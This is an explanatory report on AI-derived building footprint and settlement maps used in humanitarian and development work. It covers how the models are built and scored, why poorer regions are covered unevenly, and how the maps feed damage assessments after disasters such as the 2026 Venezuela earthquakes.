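# AI-derived building and road maps in humanitarian and development work, and unequal coverage between regions

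## What are AI-derived maps, and who makes them?

Many countries have an old census and no official building map that the public can use. Planners there often don't know how many homes a district has or where they are. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, surveys displaced households to find out what they need, but it cannot draw a sample until it knows where the households are. Uganda's energy ministry had to decide which places to connect to electricity first, but some of the settlements were not on any map. *Open Buildings*, the home page of a Google dataset, describes both cases. UNHCR used the dataset to fill the gap, as did Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that helped the ministry.

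An AI-derived map is a layer of buildings, settlements or roads that a trained model drew from aerial or satellite images. Companies, universities and public agencies now publish such maps for most of the world. Governments, relief agencies and development banks use them to estimate populations, count the buildings a flood or earthquake could hit, and track the growth of cities. In a World Bank study, *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) consider these maps most valuable where land registries and municipal records are thin, especially in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

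### Footprints and settlement layers

The maps come in two forms, building footprints and road maps. A building footprint is the outline of one building seen from above, stored as a polygon. In Google's dataset, each building has an outline, an area in square metres, a confidence score and a short location code that can be used in place of an address. The record doesn't show whether a building is a school, a grain store or a house, and a block of forty flats appears as a single outline.

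A settlement layer is a grid in which each cell records whether buildings cover the ground, or how much of it they cover. The exact contents vary by product. In the World Settlement Footprint (WSF) Tracker, made by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and MindEarth, each 10-metre cell records the half-year in which the ground first counted as built-up. In TEMPO, a grid from Microsoft (2025), each cell holds the fraction of ground under buildings and an estimate of their height. The Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives the built surface in each 100-metre cell.

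Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Building Area Estimation Products* that anyone can turn footprints into a grid of any cell size by adding up their areas. Working out individual buildings from a grid is guesswork, because a cell with 600 square metres of building may hold twelve small houses or one warehouse. To estimate building counts from grids, Balogun and colleagues divided the built area by the average size of known buildings in the same place, and treated the results as exploratory.

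Grids are better than footprints for tracking change over time. Footprints need sharp images, which are scarce and often old in rural and poor places, while grids can use the coarser images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with public data that covers the same ground repeatedly. According to Graham and Diack (2024), in *Open Buildings*, Google used Sentinel-2 for its 2.5D Temporal layer for this reason. The layer has one map for each year from 2016 to 2023, in pixels rather than outlines, and may miss very small structures such as informal shelters. Users therefore often have to choose between a detailed map of one past date and a blurred map that shows change.

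### Maps that people draw

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free world map edited mainly by volunteers, with some organised humanitarian and corporate editing. Contributors can trace a house over a satellite image or add it from local knowledge, and can record things that overhead images don't show, such as the name of a clinic. Humanitarian mapping is organised volunteer mapping of places that a crisis has struck or could strike. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a non-profit, runs humanitarian mapping campaigns in which volunteers trace buildings from high-resolution images.

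AI-derived maps cover the places where a model's maker has images and runs the model, rather than the places volunteers choose to edit. The two kinds of map have mixed, however. Microsoft (2022) released its early footprints to add to OSM and to Missing Maps, a humanitarian mapping project. Google allows people to copy its buildings into OSM but asks that a person review them first, preferably someone who knows the place, and recommends leaving out the less certain detections. A building in OSM may therefore be an outline that a model drew and a volunteer accepted. Several of the models also learned to recognize buildings partly from OSM outlines.

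### The main products

The table lists eight products that anyone can download. Of the licences shown, the Open Database License (ODbL) allows reuse if any database derived from the data carries the same licence, while CC BY 4.0 requires only credit to the maker. Ecopia, a Canadian company, also makes building and road maps from satellite images, but sells them.

| Product and maker | Type | Area | Image dates | Latest release | Licence |
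|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Buildings (Google) | Footprints | 58 million km² of Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean | Mixed, up to May 2023 | Version 3, 2023 | CC BY 4.0 or ODbL |
| Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal (Google) | Yearly grid | 58 million km² in the same regions | 2016–2023 | September 2024 | CC BY 4.0 or ODbL |
| Global ML Building Footprints (Microsoft) | Footprints | Much of the world | 2014–2024 | January 2026 | ODbL |
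| TEMPO (Microsoft) | Grid | World | Late 2020 and late 2023 | May 2026 | CDLA Permissive 2.0 (reuse with credit) |
| Global Building Atlas (Technical University of Munich) | Footprints | World | Mostly 2019 | September 2025 | Part ODbL, part non-commercial |
| Overture Maps buildings (Overture Maps Foundation) | Footprints from many sources | World | Mixed | 18 November 2026 | ODbL |
| GHSL (JRC) | Grid | World | 1975–2018; separate layer for 2022 | December 2025 | Free and open |
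| WSF Tracker (DLR and MindEarth) | Half-yearly grid | World | July 2016–January 2026 | June 2026 | Open download, with credit |

The largest footprint sets each contain more than a billion building outlines. Google's has 1.8 billion detections in an area where, according to Graham and Diack, about 54% of the world's people live. The Global Building Atlas has 2.75 billion polygons. Microsoft's set has grown fastest. Its January 2022 list totalled roughly 266 million buildings, nearly half of them in the United States. *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (Litwintschik, 2026) counts 1.41 billion across all 30,344 files of the January 2026 edition.

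A recent release can still rely on old images. Microsoft rebuilt its whole dataset for that edition, yet the images behind the footprints go back to 2014, according to *Microsoft Building Footprints*, an entry in the European Environment Agency's data catalogue. Overture publishes every month, and Overture Maps' *2026-11-18 release notes* (2026) report 10.3 million more buildings than the month before, but the product is a compilation, so its data are as old as its sources. TEMPO's makers have produced quarterly maps up to mid-2025, but the public world layers cover only two of those quarters. The full public series from 2020 on is available for only five fast-growing places, including Bamako and Lusaka.

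GHSL needs particular care because its main grid runs from 1975 to 2030 in five-year steps but is based on only five sets of satellite images, the last from 2018, according to another EEA catalogue entry. The 2025 cells are projected from earlier growth, so they would not show a new camp or a razed suburb. JRC's *Copernicus Exposure Mapping Component Built-up product 2022* (2025) describes a newer layer that shows 2022. The WSF Tracker has the most recent images of the eight. ESA's *Tracking urban expansion in hazard-prone areas* (2026) announced the tracker's official release, with updates every six months, and DLR plans to continue the series to January 2027.

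The products also draw heavily on one another. Overture starts from OSM, which supplied about 662 million of its buildings in late 2025, and fills the gaps from other sources. According to Overture Maps' *Buildings Guide*, outlines from people take priority over machine outlines from Microsoft and Google, and precision is weakest in the Global South, where the machine share is high. Lahrichi and colleagues report that the Global Building Atlas merges its own polygons with those of OSM, Google and Microsoft, that TEMPO's model was trained on Google's 2.5D layer and on Overture, and that JRC trained GHSL's model partly on Microsoft's footprints and OSM. A false building in one source can therefore appear in several maps, and two maps that agree about a village may rely on the same observation.

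Licences also limit how map makers can combine borrowed data. The Munich team had to split its atlas because the Open Database License (ODbL) on OpenStreetMap and Microsoft data conflicted with the non-commercial terms on polygons the team had derived from commercial satellite images.

### How to score a map

Coverage means whether a dataset includes an area at all. Completeness is the share of the real buildings or roads in a covered area that the map contains. Researchers measure completeness by comparing the map with reference data, meaning buildings that people drew or checked.

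An AI-derived map of a village with 100 houses might show 90 houses, of which 72 match real ones. The other 18 would be false, perhaps rocks or patches of vegetation, and 28 real houses would be missing.

Precision is the share of mapped buildings that are real: 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80. Recall is the share of real buildings that the map finds: 72 ÷ 100 = 0.72. It is completeness as a test measures it, and its complement, here 0.28, is the omission rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and runs from 0 to 1:

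F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.72) ÷ (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A map with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

Area bias is the mapped building area minus the true area, as a share of the true area. If the 100 houses cover 5,000 square metres and the 90 mapped shapes cover 5,400, the bias is +0.08. If the shapes covered exactly 5,000, the bias would be zero, even with 28 houses missing. Such a map would be good enough for estimating a province's total building area, but not for a vaccination team that needs to find each house. Balogun and colleagues found a small area bias alongside a low F1 in 3D-GloBFP, another global footprint dataset, with medians of −0.045 and 0.458 respectively.

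These scores depend on what counts as a match. The usual rule divides the area where two outlines overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts the pair if the result is at least 0.5. If a house is 10 metres square and its mapped outline is the right size but sits 3 metres to one side, the overlap is 70 square metres out of 130, or 0.54, and the house counts as found. At 4 metres the result is 60 out of 140, or 0.43, and the same outline counts as one false building and one missing house. A slight shift in the satellite image can therefore lower a score even if the model recognised every roof. Balogun and colleagues also left out every shape under 20 square metres to keep drawing errors out of the comparison, so their scores do not measure how well the smallest shelters are mapped.

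Grids need a different rule. In the same study, a 100-metre cell counted as built-up if it held at least 20 square metres of building, or 0.2% of its area, so one hut is enough. A high F1 score at that scale means that the map places settlement in the right cells, but it does not measure how many homes are in them.

Raising precision tends to lower recall, and some makers let the user choose the balance. Every building in Google's set has a confidence score, and for each download tile Google supplies the cut-offs estimated to give 80, 85 or 90% precision. A higher cut-off removes more false buildings, but also some real ones. A lower cut-off suits a team that must not miss anyone, though it will lead to some wasted trips. Most of Microsoft's records can't be filtered this way, because only about 344 million of the 1.41 billion have a confidence score, by Litwintschik's count.

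### Absent, incomplete or out of date

A village can be missing from a map for three different reasons.

A dataset may not cover a particular place. Google's two products deliberately leave out Europe and North America, so a gap in coverage doesn't always mean that a place is poor. The products also have gaps within the regions they cover, in places where Google had no image to work from.

A dataset may cover a village but include only some of its buildings. Cloud or trees may have hidden some roofs, or the model may have failed to detect them in a clear image, as can happen with small houses made of natural materials in dry areas.

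A map may also have been right when it was made but now be out of date, with newer houses missing and demolished ones still shown. After the 2018 earthquake and tsunami on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, Google's yearly layer shows the built area retreating from the coast. A footprint map made from earlier images would still show houses there. An outdated map can also score poorly in an accuracy test even if it was right when made. When Balogun and colleagues tested the edition of the WSF Tracker that matched the date of their reference data, instead of the latest edition, its F1 score rose by 0.060 on average and by 0.351 in the most extreme area. A better model would still miss a settlement built after the newest image of the area was taken.

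All three faults look like empty land on the screen, so they are easily mistaken for it. In the WSF Tracker's documentation, for example, the key labels cells with the value 0 "no settlement", but the usage notes warn that 0 means no data and should not be read as "not built".

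## How does software turn images into buildings, and where does it lose them?

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition of Google's Open Buildings, which covered only Africa, and *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Technical University of Munich's atlas. The two teams worked in much the same order. They chose satellite images, gathered examples of buildings that people had outlined, and trained a neural network to mark building pixels. Software then traced polygons around the marked pixels, discarded the doubtful ones and merged the rest with other detections or other maps. A house can be lost at any of these steps, and it reappears on the map only if another source contains it.

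### Choosing the images

Google's team had high-resolution images for 19.4 million square kilometres of Africa, or 64% of its land, and the model never searched the rest. Much of the unsearched land is probably desert, since the team found images scarce in large deserts and other uninhabited areas. But the homes of anyone who does live there are missing from the first edition.

The Munich team used an older map, the Global Urban Footprint, to decide which images to download. It divided the world into cells of 0.2 degrees, about 22 kilometres wide at the equator, and downloaded images only for cells where the map showed built-up land. *TEMPO* (Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Microsoft's grid of the same name, dates the map's radar images to 2011. If the map showed one town, the team downloaded images for the whole cell, including its villages. A remote settlement that the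 map had missed, or that people founded after 2011, got no image unless its cell contained another place that the map showed as built-up.

Clouds also keep some places off the maps. The Munich team used only scenes with less than 10% cloud, taking them from 2018 where 2019 had no suitable ones. TEMPO's makers used mosaics of each quarter's clearest views. In the mosaic for July to September 2023, only 0.43% of pixels were cloudy, but these were mostly in tropical, coastal and mountainous areas, where cloud, haze and shadow are common.

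A clear image may still be too old to show a house. Google used the most recent images it could get, but for some places these were several years old. WorldPop's *Africa Building Footprint Comparison poster* recommends that map makers publish the dates and extent of their images and the share of buildings they miss in different settings. Users could then tell an empty place from one that the images did not cover.

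Image resolution limits how small a building a model can find. Google's images of Africa had pixels 50 centimetres wide, the Munich team's 3 metres, and TEMPO's 4.7 metres. A house of 5 by 6 metres fills 120 pixels in Google's images, about three in the Munich team's and little more than one in TEMPO's. The Munich team enlarged its images fourfold before giving them to the network, but enlarging an image does not add detail.

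### Labelling the examples

A network learns what a building looks like from examples, so the choice of examples matters as much as the choice of images. Google's labellers outlined 1.67 million buildings in 99,902 images, each 300 metres across. The images came from all over Africa but were concentrated in the east and west.

The Munich team took its examples from 92 densely built cities and, to represent places without buildings, 15 areas such as ocean, forest, desert and mountains. The building outlines came from OpenStreetMap, except in China, where the team used a published dataset of 42 cities. The set had no areas specifically for villages, so a mud house on open scrub probably looked more like the empty examples than the urban ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their training data don't sufficiently cover the world's terrain.

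What counts as a building also depends on the labelling rules. Google told its labellers to ignore small outbuildings, such as grain stores, inside a family compound. Round thatched roofs can look like trees from above, so the labellers had to look for paths, clearings and shadows. Where they couldn't see the boundaries between neighbouring houses, they drew one shape around the group and marked it as "dense buildings". The team treated these groups as ordinary buildings in training, so some examples showed several homes as one.

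The people who label training images also make mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Facebook found in *Building Detection from Satellite Images on a Global Scale* (2017) that their labellers were only about 85% accurate. Google's labellers sometimes overlooked a single house in an almost empty image. In a training set, such an error trains the network to treat similar houses as background. Some of the images used by Sirko and colleagues had black strips where the satellite's view ended, and their model missed buildings beside the strips because labels there were wrong. They fixed the fault by blacking out random parts of further training images.

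### From pixels to polygons

Google used a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to pick out large patterns and then expands it to score each pixel from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to a building. Software keeps the pixels above a cut-off and treats each group of touching pixels as one building. Google Research's *Mapping Africa's Buildings with Satellite Imagery* reports that the basic model had low precision and recall in early trials.

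The hardest part was finding the edges of buildings. If the marked pixels of two houses touch, the software draws them as one building. Sirko and colleagues therefore shrank every labelled building by one pixel on each side, so that the network would learn to leave a gap, and then enlarged the detected buildings by the same amount. They also gave pixels near building edges extra weight in training. Of the techniques they tested by switching them off one at a time, this weighting made the most difference.

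Neither technique helps if the image doesn't show a gap between buildings. An alley one metre wide covers two pixels in Google's images but a third of a pixel in Munich's, where neighbouring roofs often merged. Zhu and colleagues trained a second network on deliberately roughened outlines to tidy the shapes, but merged buildings remained. Their own polygons make up a larger share of the atlas's building area than of its building count, which they attribute to this merging. In a dense settlement, such a map can get the total roof area about right but badly undercount the homes.

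Sirko and colleagues tested their model on 1,920 images from 47 areas, including informal settlements and camps for refugees and displaced people. The model scored poorly in some areas, for different reasons. In Timbuktu, Mali, the roofs were hard to tell from the sand around them. In Cairo, the model tended to split large buildings into several pieces, which raises the count. Scores were also low in two thinly populated areas, Tuelo in Sierra Leone and Macia in Mozambique, but part of the apparent error there came from labellers missing some of the buildings.

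The team's best model also learned from unlabelled images. An existing model marked the buildings, and a new model trained on those marks. More than 90% of the 100 million images the team first sampled contained no buildings, so it used its model to pick a more useful set of 8.7 million. This raised mean average precision, a score that combines precision at different levels of recall, by 0.057, with gains in cities, towns, rural areas and camps. However, places with houses the earlier model couldn't recognise had less chance of entering the new training set.

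### Confidence scores and discarded detections

Google's confidence score for a building is the average of its pixel scores. Version 3 leaves out every detection below 0.65, so users can raise that cut-off but can't lower it.

Sirko and colleagues suggested higher cut-offs for each download tile, which they estimated from about 900,000 images labelled by people. Each image was centred on an object that a model had detected, and about one in eight of these objects was judged not to be a building. The sample did not include buildings that the model missed, so it can measure precision but not recall. Sirko and colleagues state that the effect of the cut-offs on recall is unknown.

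Equally precise maps may therefore omit very different numbers of homes. In a hypothetical example, the model detects 1,000 real houses in each of two districts. In the first, which has metal roofs on green land, a cut-off of 0.66 gives 90% precision and removes 20 of the houses. In the second, mud roofs and bare rocks get similar scores, so 90% precision requires a cut-off of 0.80, which removes 400. Google's files list how many detections remain at each cut-off, but not how many of the discarded ones were real buildings.

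An experiment with shadows suggests why a confidence cut-off may discard more real buildings in unfamiliar places. For *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained networks to find shadows in aerial images of two American cities and tested them on a third. Compared with networks trained on the third city itself, these networks were much less confident about real shadows but only slightly less confident about false ones. The average differences were 0.85 and 0.15 logits, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds that a score implies.

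A score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. A fall of 0.85 in the logit cuts the odds to about 1.28 to 1, or a score of 0.56. A fall of 0.15 leaves a score of 0.72. If a real object and a false one both started at 0.75, and the real one's logit fell by 0.85 and the false one's by 0.15, a cut-off of 0.65 would remove the real object and keep the false one.

Mittal and colleagues repeated the test with building footprints in Austin, Chicago and Vienna, using one type of network, and confidence scores again fell mainly for the actual buildings. The pattern was less clear in a second set of shadow images, where background scores usually shifted too. These cities are all in rich countries, so the study identifies a mechanism that could plausibly apply in Africa or South Asia but did not measure it there.

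Map makers also use rules to discard some detections. The Munich team took the built-up areas from WorldCover, a global land cover map, widened them with a 250-metre window, and deleted every polygon outside the widened areas. This removes false buildings on snow, water and forest, but also isolated farmhouses that the network found and WorldCover missed.

TEMPO deletes buildings on ground that a surface-water map lists as permanently or seasonally under water, which could remove homes on a floodplain. It also compares each cell across four quarters and sets it to zero if at least three of them show no building, which removes any camp that first appears in the latest quarter. A quarter later, two quarters show buildings and two don't, and the camp stays on the map only if the images are clear enough. The delay is usually short, and TEMPO does show the growth of Camp Métché, a refugee camp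 in eastern Chad that opened in late 2023.

Glazer and colleagues tested this clean-up against hand-drawn outlines at sites mostly in the Global South. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.90, but recall fell from 0.92 to 0.86, so the share of built-up cells that the map missed rose from 8% to 14%, even though the network had not changed.

### Merging detections and maps

Google had several images of many places and ran its model on all of them, which produced 36 billion polygons, about 70 for every building in the finished map. Software then grouped the overlapping polygons and kept the best one from each group, based on confidence and image quality, which left 516 million. It also dropped some detections when the images disagreed. This removes errors that show up in only some of the images, but it can also remove a new house that appears only in the latest one.

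The Munich team merged its own polygons with four existing datasets, one administrative area at a time. It used Google's buildings as the base map in Africa and South America, and OpenStreetMap elsewhere. It then chose a second source based on how well each candidate covered the buildings in the base map and how much building area it added. The team kept every building in the base map and used the second source to fill the gaps.

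This recovers many houses that are too small to see in 3-metre images. But a house that appears only in a third source is still left out. Choosing by area also gives small homes little influence, because a hundred huts of 15 square metres cover no more ground than one large warehouse.

Google supplied 1.62 billion of the 2.75 billion buildings in the merged atlas. The Munich model added only 0.14 billion, about 5%, mainly in Asia. In Africa, the atlas is therefore largely a copy of Google's map and has most of the same omissions.

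### When one map trains on another

TEMPO learned from human labels only indirectly. People outlined buildings in sharp images, and Google trained a network on those outlines. That network's output became the training labels for a second network, which produced the 2.5D Temporal layer. That layer then supplied the labels for TEMPO. Glazer and colleagues also fed TEMPO's network a grid of building density from Overture.

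Houses of a type that the first network missed appear as bare ground in the labels used to train the next. If the new network finds one, the training process counts that as a mistake. Glazer and colleagues acknowledge that TEMPO inherits geographical bias in this way. They also describe a "difficulty bias" that puts traditional housing in poorer communities at a disadvantage, because small, isolated or low-contrast structures may not show up in their images.

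Training TEMPO without the Overture layer made its error about 3.5 times as large, and training it with Overture but without the satellite images made the error 2.8 times as large. Training only on pixels where Google and Overture agreed, a possible way to filter out bad labels, raised the error by 12%. All these figures measure disagreement with Google's labels, and Overture contains Google's buildings, so some of Overture's apparent value may come from that overlap.

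The hand-drawn outlines give a better idea of what TEMPO inherited. At the sites in the Global South, Overture's recall was only 0.52, while TEMPO's was 0.92 before the clean-up, so TEMPO did not simply copy Overture's gaps. The team had blanked out part or all of the Overture layer in half of the training examples to stop the network from relying on it too much. However, TEMPO's recall was almost the same as the 0.93 of Google's layer, which supplied its labels.

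A test can also miss errors when the map and the reference data share a source. Balogun and colleagues found that Overture scored higher against reference buildings from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team than against SpaceNet 7, a separate set of hand-drawn outlines. They suggest this is partly because Overture and the humanitarian data both draw on OpenStreetMap. If volunteers overlooked a hamlet, it could be missing from both the map and the reference data, and the test would record no error.

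### Moving a model to a region with few labels

A model doesn't always do worse in a place that was missing from its training data. The World Bank's disaster-risk facility, GFDRR, organised a contest in which entrants trained models to find buildings in drone images of African cities (*Open Machine Learning Challenge for Urban Resilience*, 2020). The test used four places, two of which, Lusaka and Saint-Louis, were not in the training data. The table gives the winning model's overlap ratio, calculated for each whole test area instead of for single outlines.

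| Test area | In the training data? | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Lusaka, Zambia | No | 0.892 |
| Saint-Louis, Senegal | No | 0.830 |
| Niamey, Niger | Yes | 0.819 |
| Zanzibar, Tanzania | Yes | 0.813 |

Scores were higher in the new cities than in the familiar ones. The training data covered ten other African cities and regions, and drone images are far sharper than satellite images, so this transfer was easier than most. The test areas may also have differed in difficulty. An older model from a contest in Tanzania, adapted with some of the new data, scored only 0.62 across the same four places. GFDRR also warns that the score favours large, well-defined buildings and the people who live in them, because it counts pixels rather than houses. The organisers chose this score because the labels didn't separate neighbouring buildings reliably enough.

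Other experiments found large losses. *FOTBCD* (2026) reports on models that detect changes in buildings between two dates, a harder task than drawing footprints. Models trained on two geographically narrow datasets, LEVIR-CD+ and WHU-CD, had overlap scores of only 0.30 and 0.34 on images from across France. A model trained on the more varied French images transferred better to WHU-CD, scoring 0.70, but no better to LEVIR-CD+, where it scored 0.30.

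More labels from places other than the one being mapped may not help much either. In the shadow experiments by Mittal and colleagues, moving to a new city reduced overlap by 3.5 to 7.8 points out of 100, depending on the network. Using four times as many training images from the old cities narrowed the average gap by only 0.8 points. Adjusting the new images to match the brightness of the old ones made the results slightly worse, and six of eight published methods for adapting a model gave worse results on average than leaving it unchanged. Retraining the right part of the network on about 110 labelled images from the new city closed most of the gap.

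No comparable test exists for the atlas's African buildings. Zhu and colleagues had no reference data from Africa, so they checked their map in 28 cities elsewhere. They argue that the African results are probably acceptable because the atlas performed satisfactorily in South America, where training data are also scarce. But only 4.8% of the real buildings in the South American test cities had a matching outline in the atlas.

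## How are the maps used after a disaster?

After an earthquake or a cyclone, relief agencies often count the damage by comparing new satellite images with an earlier building map. A house missing from that map can be left out of the damage count. Analysts first work out how many buildings the disaster could have hit. When new images arrive, a model grades the damage, people check some of the results, and agencies decide which areas to help first.

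The 2026 earthquake response in Venezuela included all of these steps. On 24 June, two earthquakes of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5 struck the north of the country 39 seconds apart. The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026) gives a death toll of 4,930 by 17 July.

### Counting what the disaster could have hit

Analysts can make a first count of the buildings and people in the affected area without images of the damage. Scientists estimate how strongly the ground shook in each place, and analysts lay the affected area over existing maps of buildings and population. Two days after the earthquakes, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) estimated that 1.7 million structures stood in the affected areas. It put the direct physical damage at $6.7 billion, within a range of $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion. The figures came from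 RAPIDA, a UNDP system that combines shaking models, satellite images and population data and is meant to give a first assessment within 72 hours.

Counts of this kind depend heavily on where analysts draw the boundary. WorldPop, a population-mapping group at the University of Southampton, counted more than 16 million people in the earthquakes' whole impact area. The Pacific Disaster Center's *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe* gives an initial estimate of 13.5 million people in the shaking zone. UNDP counted 8.6 million people exposed to more than moderate shaking. *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), by ACAPS, a non-profit that analyses humanitarian crises, counts 4.33 million people in the zone where structural damage begins. None of these figures is a count of people whose homes were damaged.

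Estimating the cost of damage takes more than a count of buildings. The World Bank's team sorted Venezuela's buildings into 53 types, worked out replacement costs, and modelled the damage to each type at a given level of shaking. It then adjusted the results using engineers' surveys, residents' reports and satellite damage maps. Using data up to 13 July, it estimated $19.6 billion of damage, about $14.3 billion of it to buildings. UNDP's early figure, which also left out infrastructure, was less than half of that, and even the top of its range was $5.6 billion lower. The two methods may value buildings and their contents differently, but UNDP's early figure was probably much too low.

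### Grading the damage

A damage map requires images taken after the event. How soon they arrive depends on clouds, satellite orbits and what the satellites' owners release. Many models compare an image from before the disaster with one from after it. Developers often train them on xBD, a public collection of images from 19 disasters. It includes more than 850,000 building outlines, each labeled with one of four grades, from no damage to destroyed.

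A new disaster may look different from those examples. The earlier image may be years old or missing, and the new one may come from a different camera at a different angle. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a test across 13 disasters in which a model trained on past events lost accuracy on a new one. The HASTE web platform, from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, avoids this problem by training a small model for each new scene. An analyst, who needs no programming skills, outlines some intact buildings, some damaged ones and some background on the new image. The model learns from these outlines and classifies every pixel in the scene. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

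The software next lays existing footprints over the classified image, usually footprints from Overture or Microsoft. For each one it calculates

damaged fraction = pixels classed as damaged ÷ usable pixels inside the footprint

If a footprint contains 400 usable pixels and the model classes 100 of them as damaged, the building scores 0.25. The software repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the footprint, in case the footprint is slightly out of position or rubble has fallen outside it.

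HASTE also has a faster method. A ready-made vision model turns each building's part of the image into a list of numbers, the analyst clicks on a few buildings to mark them as damaged or intact, and a simple classifier rates the rest within seconds. Robinson and colleagues tested this method on xBD. Their score is the chance that the method ranks a random damaged building above a random intact one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With labels for 1% of the training buildings, a few dozen per disaster, the best versions scored 0.84. A conventional network scored 0.77 with the same share of labels and 0.88 with all of them. The footprints in xBD line up with the images better than they usually do in an emergency, where scores would probably be lower.

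Microsoft's lab has used HASTE or its forerunners in 31 disasters since early 2023. After the Lahaina wildfire in Hawaii that August, images became available at 9 a.m. and the lab delivered its map by 1 p.m. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the lab's analysis of Mandalay showed 515 buildings with 80 to 100% damage and 1,524 with 20 to 80%. Microsoft cautioned that people on the ground still needed to verify these results. Fortune (2025) quotes Juan Lavista Ferres, one of HASTE's developers, as saying that landscapes, disasters and satellite images vary too much for one model to work everywhere.

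The UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) uses a different tool. UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, developed it with Google Research through an initiative called DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action). UNOSAT began using the tool in late 2025 and had used it in 11 emergency activations across nine countries when UN Global Pulse last reported. An analyst uploads images from before and after the disaster. Google's Open Buildings model finds the buildings, and a model called SKAI gives each one a preliminary damage score. The tool also selects a sample of buildings for checking, and the analyst can label local examples to retrain the damage model.

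In Venezuela, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) used its tool fAIr to find buildings on images from before the earthquakes and to grade the damage by comparing those images with newer ones. It combined the results with Microsoft's and asked volunteers to check the areas that either model had flagged. Sharma's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 volunteers took part within four days. According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, several volunteers marked each area as damaged or "not sure", and HOT treated the damage as confirmed if more than half chose "damaged".

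This check can remove false alarms, but it can't find damage that both models missed, because volunteers saw only the flagged areas. Sharma also warns that several volunteers can make the same mistake and that conflicting votes are hard to resolve.

### Homes missing from the earlier map

HASTE's building totals include only known footprints. The pixel map from its slower method can show rubble elsewhere, but the totals don't include it. The faster method scores only the footprints.

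Suppose a town has 1,000 homes, of which 700 are on the map, and an earthquake destroys 300. If mapped and unmapped homes are destroyed at the same rate, a perfect damage model will detect 210 destroyed homes out of 700. The rate of 30% is right, but 90 destroyed homes are missing from the count. If the unmapped homes are flimsier and half of them are destroyed, the model will detect 150 out of 700, or 21%, so both the count and the rate will be too low.

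Analysts can't easily add the missing homes from the new image, because rubble may not show how many houses stood there. Mappers therefore need images from before the disaster. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* lists a set of footprints that mappers drew from such images of La Guaira, the worst-hit state. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, reports in a post written with HOT that 451 volunteers drew about 53,000 buildings in less than a week as part of the response.

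DISHA's tool and fAIr also find buildings in an earlier image, so they can include a home that no published map shows, unless the image is too old or the model misses the roof.

Damage estimates can also leave out small homes because of a size limit. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated that 31,000 buildings were damaged around Black River and 18,000 around Montego Bay, counting only buildings larger than 50 square metres. They applied the same limit in Toamasina, Madagascar, after Cyclone Gezani in February 2026. A house of 6 by 8 metres is below the limit, and where most homes are that small, the estimate leaves out most of the damaged housing.

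Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the Black River images. HASTE marks such buildings as unknown, and anyone who reads "unknown" as "undamaged" will underestimate the destruction.

Some places get no damage map. In the forum post *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, Adesso compared a list of places with the published damage assessments and found that 67 had coverage and 42 did not. This was one person's rough check, but it fits ACAPS's warning that serious effects in Carabobo, Falcón, Miranda and Yaracuy might be going unreported while most reporting focused on La Guaira and Caracas.

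### How accurate are the damage maps?

The table gives results Robinson and colleagues report for Microsoft's damage maps. Precision and recall here measure how well the maps identify damaged buildings, not buildings in general.

| Place and disaster | Checked against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork, United States, tornado, March 2023 | Field survey | 86% | 80% |
| Black River, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | People's reading of images | 82% | 96% |
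| Montego Bay, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa | People's reading of images | 71% | 86% |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa | People's reading of images | 91% | 76% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, Cyclone Gezani, image of 15 February 2026 | People's reading of images | 79% | 97% |
| Toamasina, image of 29 March 2026 | People's reading of images | 87% | 83% |

Only the Rolling Fork figures come from a check on the ground. Elsewhere, people classified the buildings from overhead images, as the model did. If a storm or earthquake cracked the walls of a house but left its roof intact, the model and the checker would probably both classify it as undamaged, and the error would not lower the model's score.

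An independent test in Turkey gave a much worse result. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) compared Microsoft's damage map of the February 2023 earthquakes with ground records of damage to health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report that the map flagged only 43% of the damaged facilities and left 94% of the undamaged ones unflagged. To explain the missed damage, they point to rubble that fell outside the building footprints and so did not count towards any building's score. An unfamiliar landscape is unlikely to be the main reason, because Microsoft had trained this model on images of the same disaster.

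The 94% figure is less reassuring than it looks if most buildings are undamaged. If 100 of 1,000 facilities were damaged, a map with these error rates would correctly flag 43 of them and wrongly flag 54 undamaged ones. More than half of its warnings would be false, and it would miss 57 damaged facilities.

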